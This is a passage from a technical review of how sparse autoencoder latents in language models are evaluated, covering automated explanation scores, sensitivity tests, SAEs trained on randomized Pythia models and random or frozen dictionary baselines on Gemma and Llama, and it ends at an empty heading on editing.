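This latent fires on 80% of the ordinary texts that fit its description. It fires on 99% of the matching texts in the table's first test set, because half the texts in that set were selected for activating it.

The distortion is worse for rarer latents, and Paulo and colleagues report that most latents are active in less than 0.1% of the data. If a latent fires on one text in 1,000 and its description fits two in 1,000, the latent is inactive on half the texts the description fits. But a test set with 50 random non-activating texts would include one of those texts only about one time in 20.

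Random texts can expose an overly broad description if it covers something common. Detection caught the bad description of the "is" latent this way, because "is" appears so often. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that, for rare words and topics, random texts can't show whether a latent responds to a word in general or only in a particular context. They suggest taking the non-activating texts from latents with similar decoder directions.

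*SAEExplainer* (2026) used a harder test of descriptions for 50 latents. For each latent, three people read the description and chose between a text that strongly activated the latent and a similar text that did not activate it. With descriptions from the best method, they chose correctly for 43.67 latents on average, compared with 25 expected from guessing. So people can often use a good description to distinguish texts that activate a latent from similar texts that don't, at least when the activation is strong.

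### Predictable firing and little else

A latent that fires on a single word is easy to describe and predict, so it tends to score well. One latent in Paulo and colleagues' study fired on "buffer", "buff" and the name of the television character Buffy. A description limited to buffers scored 0.80 on fuzzing, and one that covered all three scored 0.95. The latent apparently responds to a string of letters regardless of the word's meaning, yet a description that lists the meanings gets an excellent score.

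A latent that detects a particular word can exist in a network that has learned nothing, because the identity of the current word is already in the input. EleutherAI tested for these latents in GPT-2 by placing an activating token among 19 random ones. In the early layers, a substantial share of latents still fired. Researchers studying random networks measure this tendency with token entropy, which is low for a latent that fires on only a few different tokens. Word detectors probably don't fully explain high scores, though. In Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found lower scores in the earliest layers than in later ones, even though one would expect early layers to have the most word detectors.

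The score also measures only the SAE's encoder, not its decoder. The description and the test are both based only on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. Shuffling the decoder directions among the latents after training would ruin the reconstruction but leave the explanation scores unchanged, apart from random variation in the language models' answers.

The pipeline also does not test whether later layers use a latent or how it affects the network's output. Some latents are hard to understand from their inputs but have a clear effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues describe one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation, but its detection score was only 0.6.

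Intervention scoring addresses such cases. It changes a latent's activity while the network generates text, then uses a language model to measure how much more likely the resulting text makes the description. These scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so the two measure quite different properties. *From Input to Output* (2026) goes further by separately scoring whether a description covers the activating texts and excludes others, whether it captures the effect on the output, and whether the activating texts and that effect make sense together.

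The pipeline scores each latent separately, so it cannot show whether the SAE has the right set of latents. A dictionary with 10,000 copies of one clear latent would get a nearly perfect average. Experimental results are less extreme but consistent with this. *C2R* (2026) introduced a training change meant to reduce feature splitting and absorption, but it made no significant difference to explanation scores. Karvonen and colleagues found that the scores generally rose with dictionary size, even as absorption got worse for most designs.

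*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) looked at latents that fire on a noun but stop firing when an adjective is added, which is odd for a latent that represents the noun. The automated-explanation scores of these latents were about as high as those of latents that stayed active, with only a weak tendency to be lower.

Averaging over latents hides further differences. On the SAEBench scale, a mean of 0.84 could come from an SAE in which every latent has a fairly good description, or from one in which 44% of latents are perfectly predictable and the other 56% have descriptions no more useful than answering "None" every time. Korznikov and colleagues found such a spread when they fixed the encoder at random values, with roughly 30% of latents still scoring above 0.7.

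### Sensitivity

The "animal" latent's problem is sensitivity, which is how reliably a latent fires on texts similar to those that activate it. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured this without a written description of the latent. They gave 15 activating texts to GPT-4.1-mini, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many activated the latent.

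The test was applied to a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents. Of the 1,347 latents with explanation scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 of those fired on at most a fifth. Sensitivity and explanation scores correlated at only 0.24.

The failures seem to be due mostly to the latents, rather than to the language model writing texts that didn't match the latents' examples. Tian and colleagues had people compare new texts that had failed to activate a latent with real activating texts, without knowing which kind they were judging. The judges rated 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the latent's examples, against 83% for real activating texts.

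Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 for Gemma Scope SAEs with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 for those with a million. Tian and colleagues found the same decline in every SAEBench design they tested, including Matryoshka. Explanation scores generally rise with dictionary size, so choosing an SAE by its explanation score would favor larger dictionaries, whose latents are less reliable detectors.

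About 6% of the high-scoring latents had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, but this share may not hold for the whole SAE. Tian and colleagues dropped 79% of the latents they sampled, because these fired too rarely or failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. The remaining latents are probably simpler than average.

The test also penalizes absorption fairly lightly. If the "animal" latent didn't fire on dogs, and a fifth of the new animal texts were about dogs, its sensitivity would be about 0.8, which is probably too high to raise concern. A latent that always fires on the word "watermelon" would have perfect sensitivity even if the network had learned nothing about watermelons.

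### Scoring without written explanations

A low explanation score can result from a poor description. Paulo and colleagues showed an explainer different sets of activating texts for the same food-related latent, and the resulting descriptions had detection scores of 0.89 and 0.54. Several methods avoid this problem by showing the scorer the activating texts instead of a description.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a contrastive test that uses two sentences that are as similar as possible, except that only one involves a certain concept. The scorer sees examples of a latent that fires on only one of the sentences and predicts which one. The motivation was that a "flower" latent, for example, might fire on a description of one kind of flower but not another, which means that either the latent or the researchers' interpretation of it is imprecise.

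In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used intruder detection to score latents. The scorer sees four texts that activate a latent and one that activates only other latents, and has to find the odd one out. Random guessing is right 20% of the time. On 56 latents from SAEs for a small language model, people averaged 65% accuracy. Their accuracy was above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the latents much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

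A method that needs less compute uses a small text-embedding model, which turns each text into a vector, to measure how similar activating texts are to one another. It worked less well. Even for the strongest activations, its AUROC was only 0.64 to 0.70, and its scores correlated at 0.48 with human scores. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the small model captures the general topic but not the particular tokens on which the latent fires.

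Intruder detection also works where features are hard to describe in words. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied it to an SAE for Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structure. Of 141 latents, 61 scored significantly above chance at the 5% level, compared with about seven expected by luck alone. Some latents track a single amino acid, which makes them interpretable by construction, like word detectors in a language model.

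These methods don't use a written description, but they still test whether a latent's firing can be predicted from the input. The "animal" latent would do well at intruder detection, because one text about something else is easy to spot among four about animals, and the intruder would rarely be about a dog.

### Predictability as a minimum requirement

Defenders of these scores can fairly reply that they never offered them as proof of a mechanism. Paulo and Belrose call a latent interpretable if a person can understand its meaning well enough to tell texts that activate it from texts that don't. Paulo and colleagues describe detection and fuzzing as "correlational", and Anthropic notes that its tests cover only one notion of interpretability. Karvonen and colleagues warn that most of their metrics are meant for comparing SAEs on the same model.

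Predictability is also a reasonable requirement, because a latent is hard to use to explain what the network does if nobody can tell when it will fire. The main exceptions are latents like the "reputation" one, which people can understand through their effects.

Some bad cases do score poorly. Paulo and colleagues got a median of 0.51 on both detection and fuzzing with random descriptions. An untrained SAE with random weights scored 0.54 and 0.55, while trained SAEs scored about 0.75. Individual neurons also did significantly worse than trained latents. However, an untrained SAE is easy to rule out because neither its encoder nor its decoder has adapted to the activations.

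A new test is weaker evidence if researchers selected it because it agreed with an old one. Anthropic's team chose among candidate tests by checking which ones improved along with the SAE's training loss, on the strong assumption that a lower loss means better features. Feature absorption lowers the loss even though it makes the dictionary wrong, so a test selected this way may reward it too. Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025) built *CE-Bench*, a test that uses pairs of contrasting stories and needs no language model as judge. They support it partly with a rank correlation of over 70% with SAEBench results, which shows that it could be a substitute that takes less compute, but not that either benchmark is right.

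Researchers have also drawn larger conclusions than a minimum requirement can support. Cunningham and colleagues used automated scores to show that their SAE's directions were more interpretable than those from other methods, a claim such scores can support. They also concluded that it is possible to resolve superposition in language models. That claim is about which directions the network itself uses, so it needs evidence about the effects of changing them. The paper included such an experiment, but only on one task.

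## Sparse autoencoders trained on random transformers

If an explanation score measures what a network has learned, it should fall when random weights replace the learned ones. To test this, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on ordinary language models and on randomized copies of them, then scored both sets of SAEs with the same pipeline. They released the first version of their paper in January 2025, then revised it for the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, adding experiments and making their claim more cautious.

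### Five versions of each model

Heap and colleagues experimented on Pythia, a family of open language models made for research, using five sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each model has a table of embeddings, the vectors that represent the vocabulary's tokens before the first layer. The researchers compared five versions of each model.

| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
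| Trained | learned | learned |
| Randomized, embeddings kept | learned | random, matched to the trained weights |
| Fully randomized | random, matched | random, matched |
| Step 0 | Pythia's values before training | Pythia's values before training |
| Control | fresh noise for every token | learned |

"Matched" means the random numbers have the same mean and variance as the trained matrix they replace. Training changes the typical size of a network's weights, so without matching, a difference between a trained and a random network might be due only to scale.

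In the control, a word gets a new random vector each time it occurs. The activations then contain no information about which words are in the text, so no description of the text can predict them and the explanation score should be at chance. This confirms that the pipeline doesn't give high scores to everything, but the control is very easy to beat. A random network's score can be much closer to the trained network's than to the control's and still be far from the trained network's.

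The SAEs used the TopK design with 32 active latents per token and 64 latents for each dimension of the activations, or about 33,000 latents for the smallest model and 262,000 for the largest. Heap and colleagues trained them on 100 million tokens of web text to reconstruct the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. For each SAE, they sampled 100 latents and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model describe them. The same model then did the fuzzing test, and the score was the AUROC of its judgments. The revision adds results for detection.

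### What the standard scores showed

Explanation scores for the random versions were generally close to those for the trained model and far from the control. An appendix gives individual fuzzing scores for Pythia-6.9B, for two latents from each version at each of eight layers. The average over 16 latents is 0.85 for the trained model, 0.87 for both matched random versions, 0.84 for step 0 and 0.49 for the control. The standard deviation between latents is about 0.11, so the differences among the first four averages are too small to be meaningful. Even with 100 latents per SAE, a gap below about 0.03 could be due to chance.

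Some descriptions scored highly even though they clearly don't fit the examples printed next to them. One latent in the trained model fires on "Kre" in surnames such as Kreiger. The explainer described it as words starting with "Re" that often indicate repetition, and the description scored 0.96. Another latent, in the fully randomized model, has only the name "Ethel" in its printed examples, but its description is about places where people gather and scored 0.94. That latent may also fire on other words that the appendix doesn't show.

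Scores rose with model size in every version except the control. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because larger models get larger SAEs, whose latents are more specific. Their main comparison can't separate the effect of model size from that of SAE size, since the number of latents grows in proportion to model width.

Reconstruction metrics followed a similar pattern. Explained variance and the cosine similarity between activations and their reconstructions were broadly alike for trained and random models, and often far lower for the control. The control's reconstruction errors also tended to grow from layer to layer, while those of the other versions shrank. Heap and colleagues speculate that Gaussian noise is the hardest input for an SAE because it has the least structure of any distribution with a given mean and variance.

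The two matched versions resembled the trained model more than step 0 did, especially in the total activity of their latents in larger models. So these measurements partly reflect the scale of the weights, which a random network can share without sharing anything the trained network learned.

Heap and colleagues varied the set-up to test whether the similarity would persist. It persisted with ten times as much SAE training data for the 70M and 410M models. It also persisted with dictionaries from 16 to 128 times the width of the 160M model, with 16 or 32 active latents. They measured variation between training runs only for the 70M model, using five random seeds. Each version of Pythia-6.9B, the largest model, took about 70 hours on one A100, a data-center GPU, so the 20 randomized copies needed for a simple significance test would take about 1,400 hours.

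Two deliberately bad SAEs for Pythia-1B show that explanation scores can detect undertraining, at least in later layers, but can fail to detect that an SAE is far too small. One SAE had only twice as many latents as the activations have dimensions, and only four could be active at once. Its explained variance and loss recovered were clearly worse than normal, but its explanation scores were about the same as normal. The other was trained on only a million tokens, and its explanation scores were slightly low in the earliest layers and dropped sharply in later ones.

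Heap and colleagues found that explanation scores favored the trained version of Pythia-70M over the random one, but that the gap closed as the models grew. One possible reason is the size of the SAE's dictionary. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. The SAE for the 70M model has too few latents to give each token its own, while the SAE for the 6.9B model has about five for every token in the vocabulary. If a random network's latents mostly detect particular words, it would score better with the larger dictionary. The 160M results count somewhat against this explanation, because the versions of that model ranked in the same order with dictionaries from about 12,000 to 98,000 latents.

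### Loss recovered has no meaning for a random network

Loss recovered is informative only if setting the activations to zero makes the network's predictions much worse, and an untrained network has no predictive ability to begin with.

Guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of $\ln 50{,}000 \approx 10.82$. Suppose an untrained network has a loss of 10.90 when left alone and 10.82 when its activations are zero, so that zeroing actually helps a little. If the loss with the SAE in place is 10.88, the formula gives

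$$\frac{10.88 - 10.82}{10.90 - 10.82} = 75\%$$

If the loss with the SAE is 10.80 instead, loss recovered is −25%. A change of 0.08 in the loss therefore moves loss recovered by 100 percentage points, even though the loss is very high in every case. Heap and colleagues plot loss recovered for all versions of the transformer but warn that the metric makes sense only for the trained version.

For that reason it can't be used to compare trained and random models directly. But the model's ordinary loss easily distinguishes a trained Pythia from a random one. The open question is whether scores for individual latents provide any evidence about learning beyond what the loss provides.

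### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues suspected that the latents of random models were simpler, and measured how many different tokens each latent responds to. For each latent, they added up its activation on every vocabulary token across the texts used to write its description. If $p_t$ is the share of the total that falls on token $t$, the token entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

With logarithms to base 2, a latent that fires only on "vegetables" has an entropy of 0. A latent with 90% of its activation on "small" and 10% on "little" has

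$$H = -(0.9 \log_2 0.9 + 0.1 \log_2 0.1) \approx 0.47$$

A latent that divides its activation evenly among eight tokens has an entropy of 3. The effective number of tokens is $2^H$, which is 1, about 1.4 and 8 in the three cases.

In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent things more abstract than single words. In the random models, it stayed low at every depth. The individual latents printed for Pythia-6.9B show the same pattern. The paper doesn't define the scale of the printed entropies, so they can only be compared with one another. Each number below is an average over eight latents.

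| Version of Pythia-6.9B | Fuzzing AUROC, layers 0–12 | Fuzzing AUROC, layers 16–28 | Token entropy, layers 0–12 | Token entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Randomized, embeddings kept | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Fully randomized | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Step 0 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Control | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

In the later layers, the trained model has the lowest explanation score of the four main models compared. Eight latents are too few to establish the size of the gap, but Heap and colleagues also note that the trained 6.9B model seemed to do worse in its later layers. This is probably because its latents there respond to more varied things, which are harder to describe in a sentence. Choosing between these SAEs by explanation score would therefore disfavor the layers where the model's own contribution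 is most visible.

Entropy can't replace the explanation score. In the later layers, the trained model and the control have the same average entropy, 0.52, because a latent that fires on noise also spreads its activity over many tokens. Entropy can also rise for trivial reasons, such as a latent firing on both "Security" and "security", which are separate tokens.

The two measures are more useful together. Of the 16 trained latents, nine have an entropy above 0.4, and four of those also have an explanation score above 0.8. One of the four fires on the first part of surnames such as Jolie and Dunham. None of the 48 latents from random models has an entropy above 0.37. In the larger sample, Heap and colleagues found that latents of random models got lower explanation scores the more tokens they responded to. This tendency was weaker in the trained model, which had some latents that responded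 to many tokens and were still easy to describe.

That result supports a common objection to the paper, that random networks score well only because single-word latents are so easy to predict. The objection seems largely true, and it counts against reading the high scores as a discovery about random networks. But the average score is still a problem, because it doesn't show how many of the latents are word detectors.

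### Preserved structure or created structure

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for why an SAE finds describable features in a random network. The input may already consist of a few active features at a time, and random layers preserve that sparsity, or random layers may make their input look sparser than it is.

The case for preservation starts with a single matrix. Suppose the input has the form the superposition hypothesis assumes,

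$$x = Dz + \varepsilon$$

where the columns of $D$ are feature directions, $z$ is a list of strengths that are mostly zero, and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. Multiplying by any matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

The product $Wx$ has the same form, with new directions $WD$ and new noise but the same activations $z$. An SAE trained on $Wx$ could therefore learn latents that fire on the same tokens as the latents of one trained on $x$. Explanation scores depend only on when latents fire, so they needn't change.

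The new directions must also stay distinguishable, and a large random matrix mostly keeps them so. In 4,096 dimensions, the width of Pythia-6.9B, a square matrix $W$ of independent Gaussian entries typically changes the cosine between two directions by only about 0.016.

The input to a fully random transformer is sparse because each token's embedding is one of about 50,000 random vectors. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so that vector is still part of the sum in the last layer. This only requires that the same token always gets the same vector, not that the model has learned word meanings. The control removes that consistency, and its explanation scores fall to chance even though it keeps the trained weights.

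But the algebra doesn't cover the nonlinear steps in a layer. Heap and colleagues first tried a small example with three sparse features in a plane, where the data points lay along three arms. After the points passed through a small random network with a ReLU, fewer of them lay between the arms, as if the network had made the data sparser.

They then tested this with artificial data that had 512 features in 256 dimensions. About five features were active at a time, some were much rarer than others, and their activity was correlated. They trained SAEs on these data and on the outputs of a random two-layer network given the same data. For comparison, they did the same with Gaussian noise that had the same mean and standard deviation. On the original data, the SAEs found the true features almost perfectly if they had enough latents and the right sparsity penalty.

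Nobody knows the true features of the random network's outputs, so Heap and colleagues had to judge SAEs on those outputs by the trade-off between explained variance and sparsity. On the network's inputs, SAEs needed far less activity to reconstruct the structured data than to reconstruct the noise. This difference was small on the outputs, which were fairly easy to reconstruct sparsely whichever input the network had received. Preserving the inputs' sparse structure wouldn't by itself produce that result, because the noise has none.

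They repeated the test with word vectors from GloVe, an older method that learns them by counting which words occur near each other. The word vectors were also easier to reconstruct sparsely than matching noise, but by a smaller margin than the artificial data. Both the word vectors and the noise became easier to reconstruct after passing through the random network.

This is some evidence that random layers create apparent sparsity, but it relies on the reconstruction-sparsity frontier, which a wrong dictionary can also do well on. A more mundane explanation is that two random matrices in a row stretch some directions much more than others. More of the output's variance then lies along a few directions, so an SAE can reproduce the output with fewer latents even if the output contains no features. The Gaussian controls don't rule this out because they match the network's inputs, not its outputs.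 Heap and colleagues leave open which of their two explanations matters more in transformers. Most of the printed latents fire on one or a few tokens, which seems to fit preservation better.

### A one-layer model and chess models

Earlier results with random weights look different. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model and on a copy of the model with random weights. Many latents from the random copy fired on single tokens, such as "file" and "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary subsets of contexts like computer code, and the researchers couldn't find a sensible interpretation of them. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the text alone provides.

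That conclusion came from people inspecting the latents. The automated scores seem to have distinguished the two models less clearly, and to have favored the trained one mainly after some adjustment for single-token latents. On this reading, the two papers agree more than their main claims suggest, because both found word detectors in random networks and something more in trained ones.

Heap and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to scale. Their smallest model reproduces the earlier finding that scores can separate trained from random networks, but their larger models don't. This is plausible, but the experiments on the one-layer model and Pythia-6.9B differ in more than model size. Bricken and colleagues studied neurons inside the layer, where the current token's vector isn't simply added to the result as it is in the residual stream. They also trained their SAEs on 8 billion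 activations, 80 times as many as Heap and colleagues used in their main experiments.

The other apparent conflict is with 2024 work on chess, in which SAEs for models trained on game transcripts did much better than SAEs for random models. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because the sparse structure of text already lines up with meaningful concepts. The token "vegetables", for example, is itself a concept, so a latent that only detects that token gets a sensible description. A chess transcript lists moves, so working out which piece is on a given square requires keeping track of the moves so far, which a random network doesn't do just by passing on the latest one.

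If this is right, the problem with explanation scores is worst for properties that are visible in a single token. The scores might be better evidence of learning if researchers restricted them to properties that a network has to compute from several tokens. The chess result only suggests this, because the experiments differ in more than subject matter.

### Is the autoencoder right about the random network?

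Heap and colleagues first titled their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. In the abstract, they described the latents of random and trained models as "similarly interpretable", and in the introduction they suggested that SAEs provide only limited insight into what a model has learned. They later changed the title to one about metrics. In the revised abstract, they limit the similarity to "many settings" and call the usual scores useful but insufficient. They also state in the conclusion that SAEs for trained models may well find meaningful features.

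The narrower claim is better. The first title's claim that the latents of random networks are interpretable rests on their high explanation scores, but the experiment gives reason to doubt that such scores establish interpretability. Similar averages also can't show that two sets of latents are alike, and the entropy results indicate that these two sets differ.

Defenders of SAEs can go further and argue that the method worked correctly, since a random network does pass on its input. This seems right for many latents. One latent in the fully randomized Pythia-6.9B fires only on "vegetables" in its top examples, and the network does carry that information. Trained models carry it too, especially in their early layers, so similar latents in trained and random networks may accurately describe something the networks share.

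The reply is less convincing for latents that combine unrelated words. According to the explainer, another latent in the same network responds to years such as 2009, the words "governor" and "achieved", and the ending "-ceiver". That description scored 0.98. The random weights may have happened to give these tokens similar activations, in which case the latent reflects a real but useless property of the network. Or the grouping may be a product of the SAE, because the TopK design uses 32 latents on every token, even when fewer would be enough to reconstruct the activation.

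The experiment with Gaussian noise raises a further difficulty. The random network had no structure in its inputs to pass on, but its outputs were still easier for SAEs to reconstruct sparsely than its inputs.

Even where the reply succeeds in defending the SAE, it doesn't justify using the SAE's scores as evidence of learning. It also doesn't help when the network is trained but part of the dictionary is random, as in the frozen baselines of Korznikov and colleagues.

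## Random dictionaries fitted to trained networks

Heap and colleagues randomized the language model and trained the SAE normally. In their second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues instead used trained language models and kept part of the SAE from learning.

### What each baseline can still learn

The main experiments used activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. The researchers repeated them on layer 19 of the same model and on layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, a larger model. Each SAE had 32 latents per activation dimension, or 73,728 for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. Training one SAE on 500 million tokens of web text took about 12 hours on one A100 GPU. The normal SAEs and the three frozen baselines were trained on the same data in the same order.

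The Frozen Decoder has fixed, random decoder directions. Its encoder trains freely, so the SAE can still learn to fire each latent on the activations where that latent's random direction improves the reconstruction.

Each latent in the Frozen Encoder instead has a random, fixed pattern. Training can change the direction the latent adds and the threshold at which it fires. Raising the threshold makes the latent fire less often but doesn't change which activations match its pattern best.

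In the Soft-Frozen Decoder, the encoder trains freely, and each decoder direction can move as long as its cosine similarity with its starting direction stays at or above 0.8.

All three baselines therefore learn something, unlike the untrained SAE that scored near chance in the tests by Paulo and colleagues. The starting directions can also contain information about the language model. For their main Frozen Decoder results, Korznikov and colleagues drew random directions with the same covariance as Gemma's activations, so more of them lie along the directions in which the activations vary most. They also tried directions drawn uniformly, which contain no information about Gemma.

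### The scores side by side

The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma, with an L0 of 160. "Matched" means that the random values have the same covariance as the real activations. A dash marks versions whose explanation scores the paper shows only in plots.

| Version | Explained variance | Explanation score | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
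| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.90 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.88 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Decoder, matched | 0.570 | — | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen Decoder, uniform | 0.430 | — | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.562 |
| Frozen Encoder, uniform | 0.475 | about 30% of latents above 0.7 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |
| Frozen Encoder, matched | 0.112 | — | 0.609 | 0.682 | 0.400 |

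The paper's abstract reports that the baselines match fully trained SAEs on explanation scores (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72), but no single baseline achieved all three figures. The probing figure comes from the Frozen Decoder and the editing figure from the Soft-Frozen Decoder. The explanation figure also appears to come from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, though the body of the paper gives 0.88 for it. Choosing the best baseline for each score makes the match look closer than it is for any one baseline. A summary on the Hugging Face page for the paper by Korznikov and colleagues attributes the matches to components that are "never trained", but the Soft-Frozen Decoder's directions are trained.

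The fully frozen baselines were much worse at reconstruction. With JumpReLU, they explained 58% of the variance when the decoder was frozen and about 60% when the encoder was frozen, compared with 85% for the trained SAE. The Soft-Frozen version explained 79%, similar to a fully trained SAE of the older ReLU design, but it left about 40% more variance unexplained than the trained JumpReLU SAE.

Explanation scores depend only on when a latent fires, which the Soft-Frozen Decoder does not directly restrict, so the close match on these scores is less surprising than it looks. The Frozen Encoder is a harder test, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, where guessing would score 0.5.

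Some of those latents still look meaningful. One of the best, according to its automated description, fires on names of sports teams, although its pattern is random. This is likely because Gemma's activations for team names lie close together, and a random pattern with a high threshold happened to pick them out. The latent would then reflect something Gemma had learned, even though training the SAE had not shaped its pattern. By contrast, a random network has no learned grouping for a word detector to reflect.

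### How random the directions are

The Frozen Decoder and the Soft-Frozen Decoder differ more than their names suggest. Some arithmetic that isn't in the paper shows by how much.

The cosine between two random directions in $n$ dimensions averages zero and is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size. For Gemma, $n = 2304$, so a typical cosine is about ±0.02. The closest of 73,728 uniformly random directions has a cosine of only about 0.09 with any given feature, so a dictionary of such directions contains nothing close to that feature.

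It can still reconstruct a fair amount. Take any activation vector, after subtracting the average, and find the 160 random directions that match it best. Add them together in proportion to their cosines with the vector. If $s$ is the sum of the squared cosines, the best overall scale gives

$$\text{explained variance} \approx \frac{s}{1+s}$$

With 73,728 directions in 2,304 dimensions, $s$ is about 0.69 and the explained variance is about 0.41. For the Llama dictionary, the explained variance is about 0.30. The BatchTopK Frozen Decoders with uniform directions reached 0.43 and 0.40 on the two Gemma layers and 0.27 on Llama, so their trained encoders did little or no better than this simple recipe, which works equally well on vectors that contain no features.

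At this width and L0, an SAE can reach an explained variance of about 0.4 with almost no learning. The fully trained SAE reaches 0.85, so explained variance does distinguish a learned dictionary from a fully random one here. However, someone who took 0 rather than 0.4 as the baseline would overestimate how much the SAE had learned.

The Soft-Frozen directions are much less random. At the limit of the constraint, a direction has the form

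$$d_j = 0.8\,w_j + 0.6\,u_j$$

where $w_j$ is the random starting direction and $u_j$ is any direction at right angles to it. Training chooses $u_j$. If a feature happens to be at right angles to $w_j$, the latent can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with that feature. Starting from the best of the 73,728 random directions, it can reach $0.8 \times 0.09 + 0.6 \times 0.996 \approx 0.67$. A cosine of 0.6 between two random directions would be 29 standard deviations from zero.

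Several latents together can approximate a feature more closely than one can. If four latents all turn toward the same feature and fire at equal strength, their learned parts add up while their random parts partly cancel, so their sum has a cosine of about 0.83 with the feature. With ten latents, the cosine is about 0.92. An SAE with 160 active latents could combine them this way, although nobody has shown that the Soft-Frozen SAEs do.

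Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within cosine 0.8 of any starting direction is below $10^{-315}$, so a Soft-Frozen latent essentially never points exactly along a feature. They conclude that the baseline's strong scores must come from combinations of nearly fixed random directions with "vanishingly small adjustments". This doesn't follow, because a cosine of 0.8 allows each direction to turn by up to 37°, which is enough to put a large share of a learned feature into it.

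The Soft-Frozen result therefore shows less about randomness than the Frozen Decoder result does, but it suggests that a dictionary can score well without representing features accurately. The same researchers counted a feature in their synthetic data as recovered only if a latent had a cosine above 0.8 with it. By that standard, a Soft-Frozen dictionary would recover practically none of Gemma's features, whatever those features are, but its explanation score is nearly as high as a trained dictionary's and its editing score is slightly higher.

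### Do trained dictionaries stay near their random start?

Korznikov and colleagues chose 0.8 after watching a normal JumpReLU SAE train. After 5% of the training steps, its explained variance had reached 0.80, against 0.86 at the end, while most decoder directions had barely moved. After 10%, explained variance was 0.82 and many directions had a cosine of around 0.8 with their starting values. They proposed that SAEs may be in a "lazy training" regime, in which a network fits its data through small changes to its initial weights. If so, the dictionary of an ordinary SAE would also be mostly random, and the Soft-Frozen baseline would be a fair imitation of it.

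These observations cover only the start of training. The rise from 0.80 to 0.86 is also substantial, because it removes 30% of the remaining error, and the directions may change a lot during it.

The paper's scores suggest that at least some directions in the normal SAE moved further from their starting values than the Soft-Frozen SAE allows. Both SAEs started from the same random values and trained on the same data in the same order, so the constraint would have made no difference if every direction in the normal SAE had always kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with its start. But the Soft-Frozen SAE left about 40% more error. The scores don't show how many directions moved past that limit, or how far past it they went.

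Lazy training may still describe undertrained SAEs. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares dictionaries from different random seeds with each other and with random dictionaries. When compute was limited, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between the trained dictionaries was still within 1.5% of the value for random dictionaries. A flat reconstruction curve is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary directions have converged.

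### Why a large dictionary does well at probing

Sparse probing tests whether individual latents correspond to familiar concepts, such as a text's language, its sentiment or the profession of the person it describes. For each concept, the researcher compares every latent's average activity on positive and negative examples and selects the latent with the largest difference. A simple classifier then predicts from that latent alone whether an example is positive or negative, where guessing would score 50%. A second version uses the best five latents.

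Korznikov and colleagues suspect that the frozen baselines do well because their dictionaries are large. With tens of thousands of random latents, some will match a concept by chance.

Suppose, for example, that the activations vary equally in 100 directions and hardly at all in the rest, and that two equally common classes of text differ by two standard deviations along one direction within that 100-dimensional space. A classifier using exactly that direction would be 84% accurate. A typical random pattern has a cosine of about 0.1 with that direction and would give 54% accuracy. The best of 73,728 random patterns has a cosine of about 0.4 and would give 66%, ignoring any information lost when the latent is off. Although the match is accidental, the accuracy would be similar on new texts, because the latent does respond to part of the difference between the classes.

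This explanation fits the Frozen Encoder, which scored 0.638. It is less convincing for the Frozen Decoder, which came closest to the trained SAE. Probing uses only the latents' activity, not their decoder directions, and the Frozen Decoder's encoder was trained. Its score of 0.692 may mean that an encoder can learn useful detectors even when the decoder is random, rather than that random latents are good enough.

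Measurement noise is also part of why the scores look alike. For one public SAE on the same layer of Gemma, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* estimated that the smallest difference a single pair of runs can establish is 0.035 when probing with one latent and 0.012 with five. In the table, the gap between the trained SAE and the best baseline is 0.029 with one latent, below that minimum, but 0.052 with five, more than four times the minimum. At layer 19, the one-latent gap was above 0.035 for both BatchTopK (0.048) and JumpReLU (0.077).

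So the headline match on probing depends on using one latent at one layer of Gemma. The result for Llama is less clear. The revised paper's significance tests show no reliable difference between the trained and Soft-Frozen SAEs on single-latent probing, but the scores have standard deviations of around 0.04, which could easily hide a difference of a few points.

### How a trained mask helps with editing

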